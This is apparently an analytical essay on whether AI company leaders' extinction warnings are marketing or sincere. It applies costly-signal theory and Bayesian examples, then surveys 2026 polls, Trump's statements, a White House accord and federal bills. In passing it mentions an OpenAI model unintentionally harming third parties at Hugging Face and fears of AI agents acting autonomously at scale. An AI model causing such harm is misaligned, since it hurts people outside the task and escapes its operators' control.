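The model assumes that listeners know which way the speaker leans, but people disagree about which way AI executives lean. Critics think alarm helps the companies, while Trump thought it would ruin them. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that AI companies routinely play the danger down. They contrast Altman's 2015 blog post on the threat to humanity with his 2023 testimony to Congress, when he talked about privacy, children's safety, disinformation and cybersecurity instead. Altman signed the statement on extinction two weeks after that testimony, so he was hardly hiding his view. But he may have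 chosen what to emphasise for each audience, and a listener who doesn't know whether he is overstating or understating the danger can't correct for it just by discounting what he says.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how actions can be more informative than words. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so only the more productive workers, who would spend 0.75, get the education. Education then shows employers who is productive, even if it has taught nobody anything useful.

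A costly signal works because it is harder for some people to send than for others. Two researchers at an AI company might stand to lose equally valuable shares by leaving, but one thinks the company's work is harmless and the other thinks it could kill everyone. The second is more likely to leave, because leaving also means escaping work that seems monstrous. An interview about the end of the world reveals less about sincerity, because a cynic and a sincere believer could both enjoy giving it. Anthropic's six-week training delay falls somewhere in between, because the company lost time but its shares rose when the delay was announced.

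### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, can show how much difference this makes. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone initially sees a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, meaning that an unfettered race would end in catastrophe. Then out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the danger is real in 100 and not real in the other 900.

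Suppose the head of an AI company then gives a warning. Suppose also that this was 80 percent likely if the danger is real and 60 percent likely if it isn't, since a warning might be good for business either way. There would be a warning in 80 of the 100 dangerous cases and 540 of the 900 safe ones. Of those 620 cases, 80 are dangerous, or about 13 percent.

Now suppose a researcher gives up a fortune to resign and warn the public. If this has a 5 percent chance of happening when the danger is real and a 1 percent chance when it isn't, it happens in 5 of 100 dangerous cases and 9 of 900 safe ones. The probability that the danger is real rises from 10 percent to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. The resignation is unlikely either way, but it is much better evidence than the executive's warning because it is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

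| What happens | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company head gives a warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| The company head doesn't | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| A researcher makes a costly resignation | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| A chipmaker says there is no danger | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| The chipmaker gives a warning | 20% | 10% | 18% |

A critic who thinks company heads would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger is real can reasonably give their warnings little weight. But the same critic should give much more weight to the absence of a warning, which on these numbers would cut the probability by nearly half. Someone who would dismiss both alarm and calm from an executive as hype is no longer using what executives say as evidence.

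### Three reasons to be careful with resignations

A personal sacrifice is better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. Suppose a resignation proves that a researcher is afraid. Suppose also that 50 percent of such researchers would be afraid if the danger were real, and 40 percent would be afraid if it were not, because they had read the same books and worked with frightened colleagues. Learning of the fear would then raise a 10 percent probability that the danger is real to only about 12 percent. A resignation can be as informative as the one in the table only if insiders are good at telling whether the danger is real.

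How reliable these insiders are depends on what they are talking about. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he says it doesn't. OpenAI's testers knew how much time they had to test a model. But none of them has seen a superintelligence, so their forecasts about one deserve less weight than their reports of what happens at work, however much they are willing to give up to speak out.

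Warnings from people who influence one another are also not independent. Suppose the probability that the danger is real starts at 10 percent, and a researcher's resignation is five times as likely if it is real as if it is not. Three researchers resigning independently would raise the probability to about 93 percent. If the second and third left only because the first persuaded them, it would rise to about 36 percent, the same as after one resignation. The people who warn about superintelligence are somewhere between those extremes, since many of them have worked together and read each other's drafts. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are therefore stronger evidence than one signature, but far weaker than 1,171 independent judgements would be.

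Finally, the example follows one researcher picked in advance, whereas newspapers report on whoever resigns. Suppose a company has 100 such researchers who each decide separately. The chance that at least one resigns is then about 99 percent if the danger is real and 63 percent if it isn't. News that somebody had resigned would therefore raise a 10 percent probability that the danger is real to only about 15 percent. Knowing how many researchers had resigned and how many colleagues agreed with them would be more useful, which is why the public support for Coxon from people still at Anthropic mattered.

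### Sceptics who stand to gain

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, and a slower race would need fewer of them. His claim that there is too much alarm therefore deserves roughly the same discount as an AI executive's warning. In the table, a chipmaker's reassurance lowers the probability only from 10 percent to 9. A warning from Huang that AI might kill everyone would be much more persuasive, because it could reduce Nvidia's sales.

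The officials who dismissed Coxon had interests of their own. The Trump administration has promised to win the race, so it would be embarrassing to admit that winning could be catastrophic. Emil Michael had also recently opposed Anthropic in a bitter dispute. Neither fact makes their view wrong, and Michael could have been right that the market and cooperation would limit the harm.

Statements from rival companies are harder to interpret, because a company behind the leader can gain whether people believe the danger is real or dismiss it. Meta saves money if legislators think the danger is imaginary. A company trying to catch up could also benefit if the leader took the danger seriously enough to slow down. That is a reason not to give too much weight to Musk's "Dario is right", although Musk said similar things long before he had a rival AI company.

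Even people with no financial interest disagree with each other about the danger. Bengio is very worried, while superforecasters mostly aren't. Listeners who can't judge the technical arguments could start with a middling estimate of the risk and change it as insiders report facts that others can check, such as what an AI agent did during a test.

### Whom does the public believe?

Many Americans share the companies' fear but don't trust the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 percent of adults must have held both views. Only 3 percent trusted those leaders a lot. If the companies meant their warnings to win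 public trust, the warnings have failed, though they could still have impressed customers or investors.

Politico asked about the marketing charge directly that month, in a poll of more than 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Some of the other 74 percent may have had no opinion, rather than believing the leaders were sincere. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70 percent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent among those who had voted for Trump, even though he has called the danger a hoax.

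The two-thirds include the 17 percent of Politico's respondents who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, though it is unclear how literally to take their answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed in early June, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. People who sincerely expected extinction would probably rank it above everyday concerns such as grocery prices. Many of these answers may express a general unease about AI that existed before the September headlines, though the headlines could have heightened it.

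Polls give no sign that the warnings transformed public opinion about the speed of AI development. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. In that poll, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Pew's respondents could also answer that they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share of people who expect AI to do them more harm than good, which was 53 percent in September.

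Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats (76 percent) and most Republicans (54 percent) thought AI was developing too fast.

Public views on what to do about AI depend heavily on the poll question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 47 percent chose to slow down, while 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed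 that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause.

Americans seem to support AI safety rules more when they aren't reminded of a rival such as China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans are split on whether to slow down if that could mean falling behind. Yet 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll covered by *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

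The public also doesn't share the companies' emphasis on AI that acts by itself. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. If the companies were trying to sell the public a story about runaway AI, many people who fear AI still worry more about human misuse.

A broader comparison by Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found the result in its title in all five surveys it covered. These findings count against the claim that the public worries about AI only because it believes what AI companies say. They are not evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, since most of the public knows less about AI than the executives it distrusts.

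### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's language changed more than his position during the autumn. The day before he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to Hendrix. He also said he wanted to stay ahead of China.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't necessarily mean that Trump had come to accept the warnings. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term this way too. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

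In early November Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He no longer dismissed the danger entirely, but he still opposed the strict, binding rules that Amodei wanted.

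Trump may have changed his mind about the evidence, or he may have been responding to the polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published a month before the midterm elections, in which most voters thought his administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough. Like an executive, a politician who accepts guardrails just before an election has an interest in seeming concerned, and his words deserve a similar discount.

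Outsiders also can't learn much about which companies are worried from who signed the accord. Nvidia signed it even though Huang thinks there is too much alarm, and the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Spence's terms, signing is about equally easy for a frightened company and an unconcerned one. Signing could become more informative, because the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. An auditor free to publish bad findings would threaten a careless company more than a careful one.

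Some members of Congress want to go much further. Transformer's comparison of the three main federal proposals describes how differently they treat the companies:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, although the regulator it created could block dangerous models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
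- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. By 4 December the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Amodei feared in September that a swarm of AI agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months.

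Legislators could support these proposals without trusting the executives. A government evaluator inside a company could see whether the company was skipping tests, so the public would no longer have to decide whether to take its word. People who think the warnings are marketing have as much reason to want such inspections as people who believe them.

### What commentators have concluded

Paris Marx dismisses the warnings as publicity, while Scott Alexander dismisses the charge that they are marketing. Both write as if knowing why people give the warnings would largely settle whether to worry.

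Others think a warning can be both true and useful to the speaker. Serazio, for example, calls the warnings a sales pitch but allows that the risks may be real.

Soares and Yudkowsky most sharply separate a speaker's motives from the truth of the warning. They write that executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave", and that people should study the technology instead of companies' press releases. They think some cynicism about AI executives is justified. By their account, they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and later advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. But they think it would be strange to conclude from an executive's dishonesty that AI can't be dangerous.

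This is right about machines, but it is less helpful to people who can't judge the arguments and need to know whom to trust. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that motives offer "a little" evidence about that. They also rely on testimony themselves, listing worried people with no corporate interest, including the late Pope, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15 percent. Khan then headed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices monopolies, so she should have been quick to suspect a corporate ploy. Her estimate is useful evidence that the fear isn't confined to companies. But her job gave her no special knowledge of superintelligence, so the estimate is very weak evidence about how an AI system would behave.

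People can easily agree that a warning can be both true and profitable and still disagree about almost everything else. Soares and Yudkowsky think that rushing ahead is likely to get everyone killed. Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and that their warnings help the industry, but he denies that a language model can pursue anything. Watching what AI agents do without being told to might narrow this disagreement, but learning more about Anthropic's finances would not.
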